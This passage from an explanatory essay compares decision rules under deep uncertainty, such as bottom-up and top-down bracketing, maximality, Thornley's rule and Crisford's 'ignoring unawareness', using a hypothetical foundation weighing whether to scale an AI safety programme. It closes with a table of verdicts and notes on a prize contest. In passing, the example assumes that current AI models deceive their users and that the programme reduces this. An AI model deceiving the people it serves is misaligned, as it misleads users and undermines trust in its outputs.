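To apply this method, the foundation needs to know how the totals of +10 and −8 divide among the people affected. Suppose the programme does 1 point of good for people who use AI products now, because the models deceive them less, and its effect on future generations is +9 or −9. Bracketing sets aside the effect on future generations and leaves the 1 point, so the foundation should scale. Now suppose present users lose 1 point, perhaps because the trained models are less useful, and the effect on future generations is +11 or −7. The totals are the same, but bracketing leaves a loss of 1 point, so the foundation should not scale.

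The result also depends on how people divide up the effects. Kollin and colleagues describe two methods. Bottom-up bracketing considers each beneficiary separately, leaves out those for whom the better option is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which one option is clearly better or the two are equally good, and reaches a verdict unless an option is better for some of those groups and worse for others.

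Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can conflict. Suppose programme A gives present users 1 point and one of two future groups 10 points, while programme B gives present users nothing and the other future group 20 points. Nobody has any idea which future group would benefit from which programme. Either way, B does 20 points of good in total and A does 11. Bottom-up bracketing still favours A, because only present users have a clear stake. Top-down bracketing favours B, because B is better for everyone taken together. For this reason Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down method.

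Top-down bracketing has an odd result of its own, however. If a second present user would also gain 1 point from A, and each present user is paired with one of the future groups, top-down bracketing favours A for each pair taken alone but B for all four beneficiaries together. Both methods can also produce circular preferences, which expose people to losing money through a series of trades. Kollin and colleagues extend their theory to sequences of choices to prevent this.

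*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a pseudonymous essay by Impartial Partially that shared second prize, defends the bottom-up method. In comments included in Aldred and Tremlett, DiGiovanni summarises its argument that altruistic reasons come from individual people. On this view, if one person has a complaint against an option and nobody else clearly has a complaint against either option, it is hard to see why a group's interests should override hers.

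Mogensen objected that the method depends on how people identify individuals. If someone invents a name for whoever would be well off under one option, choosing the other option is certain to be worse for the person with that name. Kollin and colleagues had foreseen some trouble with identifying people, since present choices affect who is born, and they suggest using regions of space and time instead. DiGiovanni favours moments in people's lives.

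He also doubted that the best versions of bracketing would give much practical guidance, because an action can be clearly good for some future people and clearly bad for others. For example, the foundation could divide future generations into a group that gains 11 points from scaling under the optimistic distribution and 2 under the pessimistic one, and a group that loses 2 and 11 respectively. Together they still gain 9 points under the first distribution and lose 9 under the second, but neither group can be left out, because the effect on each is now clear. The bottom-up method therefore adds up all three stakes, which again gives +10 or −8. Under the top-down method, scaling is good for present users and the first group taken together, but bad for present users and the second group taken together. Neither method settles whether to scale, although the programme's effects are the same as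 when the foundation treated future generations as one beneficiary.

When bracketing does give guidance, Kollin and colleagues think it favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the far future. If the foundation values AI safety mainly for its effect on future generations, it would have to set aside most of its reason for funding the work, and a programme worth 1 point to present users might look poor beside a health charity. The foundation could also lose a reason to do research, since, as a commenter on Clifton's forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* noted, the value of information can be bracketed away along with direct effects.

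### Leaving the decision to other norms

If impartial reasons favour neither choice, the foundation can still follow other norms, such as honesty and keeping promises. A rule against risking harm to others would favour not scaling. If the foundation has promised to send engineers to laboratories, keeping that promise favours going ahead. If it has told donors that it funds only proven programmes, honesty counts against going ahead. These norms can conflict, and they are little help in deciding whether to spend $2 million or $10 million.

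A funder who gives weight to both impartial reasoning and other moral views has to combine them. Clifton described a choice among three actions. The first is great by common-sense morality but nowhere-optimal. The other two are unremarkable by common-sense morality, and each is best under one distribution and terrible under the other. He thought the first should at least be permissible. Thornley agreed that an action his rule forbids on impartial grounds may still be permissible all things considered, just as someone may refuse to push a person in front of a trolley even if that would save five others. So if the foundation had promised a laboratory the half-size pilot, it could run the pilot without rejecting Thornley's argument.

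### Ignoring unawareness

Another, more pragmatic response is to act as if the argument for cluelessness were wrong. If the argument is right, no choice is better on impartial grounds, so acting this way loses nothing. If it is wrong, acting this way may do a lot of good. Toby Crisford defends a version of this response in *A case for ignoring unawareness*.

The reasoning is incomplete because the foundation might have other reasons for its choice. If honesty or a promise counts against scaling and impartial reasons favor neither option, scaling is morally worse in that respect. The foundation also needs to know which effects it would be ignoring, since it could leave out all distant effects or try to estimate every one.

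Crisford answers the second problem by assuming, before seeing any evidence, that most actions differ only modestly in their total effects. Speculative arguments for enormous effects then barely change the estimate, while good measurements change it a lot. Suppose the foundation's prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 point. It measures the benefit to present users as 1 point, with a standard error of 0.5, and multiplies this estimate by 1/(1 + 0.25) to get 0.8. It estimates the distant effects as +9 or −9, with a standard error of 10, and multiplies either estimate by 1/(1 + 100) to get about +0.09 or −0.09. Scaling is then worth between 0.71 and 0.89 points, so the foundation should scale.

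With a prior standard deviation of 10 points, the distant effects shrink only to 4.5, and scaling is worth from about −3.5 to +5.5. The verdict therefore depends on assuming that large effects are rare. Crisford defends that assumption partly on the grounds that it makes decisions possible. That reason will not persuade anyone who thinks AI safety matters because its effects could be enormous.

### Where the rules conflict

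The table applies each rule to the original example, in which the programme's effect is +1 point for present users and either +9 or −9 for future generations. Present people bear the pilot's set-up cost, so the pilot's effect on them is −0.5 points.

| Rule | Scale or not? | Pilot that teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess with equal weights | Scale | Reject |
| Maximality, without the coin | Either | Permitted |
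| Thornley's rule | Either | Reject |
| Graded preference | Scale, by 1/9 | Reject, by 1/9 against doing nothing |
| Bracketing, with future generations as one group | Scale | Reject |
| Other norms | Depends on promises and duties | May be permitted |
| Ignoring unawareness, with a small prior spread | Scale | Reject |

Four of the rules favour scaling, but for only two separate reasons. The best guess and the graded formula treat the two ends of the range evenly, while bracketing and ignoring unawareness rely on the measured benefit to present users. If that benefit became a loss of 1 point while the totals stayed the same, the first two would still favour scaling and the other two would oppose it. The foundation would then have to decide whether to trust an even-handed guess about the distant future or the part of the effect it can measure, and Thornley's rule would permit either.

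The judges awarded all three main prizes but not the $50,000 prize, which Aldred and Tremlett say remains open. Among the judges, DiGiovanni and Clifton had co-written the bracketing paper and Mogensen had written *Maximal cluelessness*, so they knew the subject well but were also being asked to revise their own published views.

The foundation can still reject the pilot that would provide no information, unless it owes that pilot to someone. It then has to choose between scaling and not scaling, and the choice depends on whether its staff trust equal weights, the measured benefit or an existing promise most. They should decide this before working out which option each rule favours, because otherwise they can pick whichever rule supports the programme they already like.
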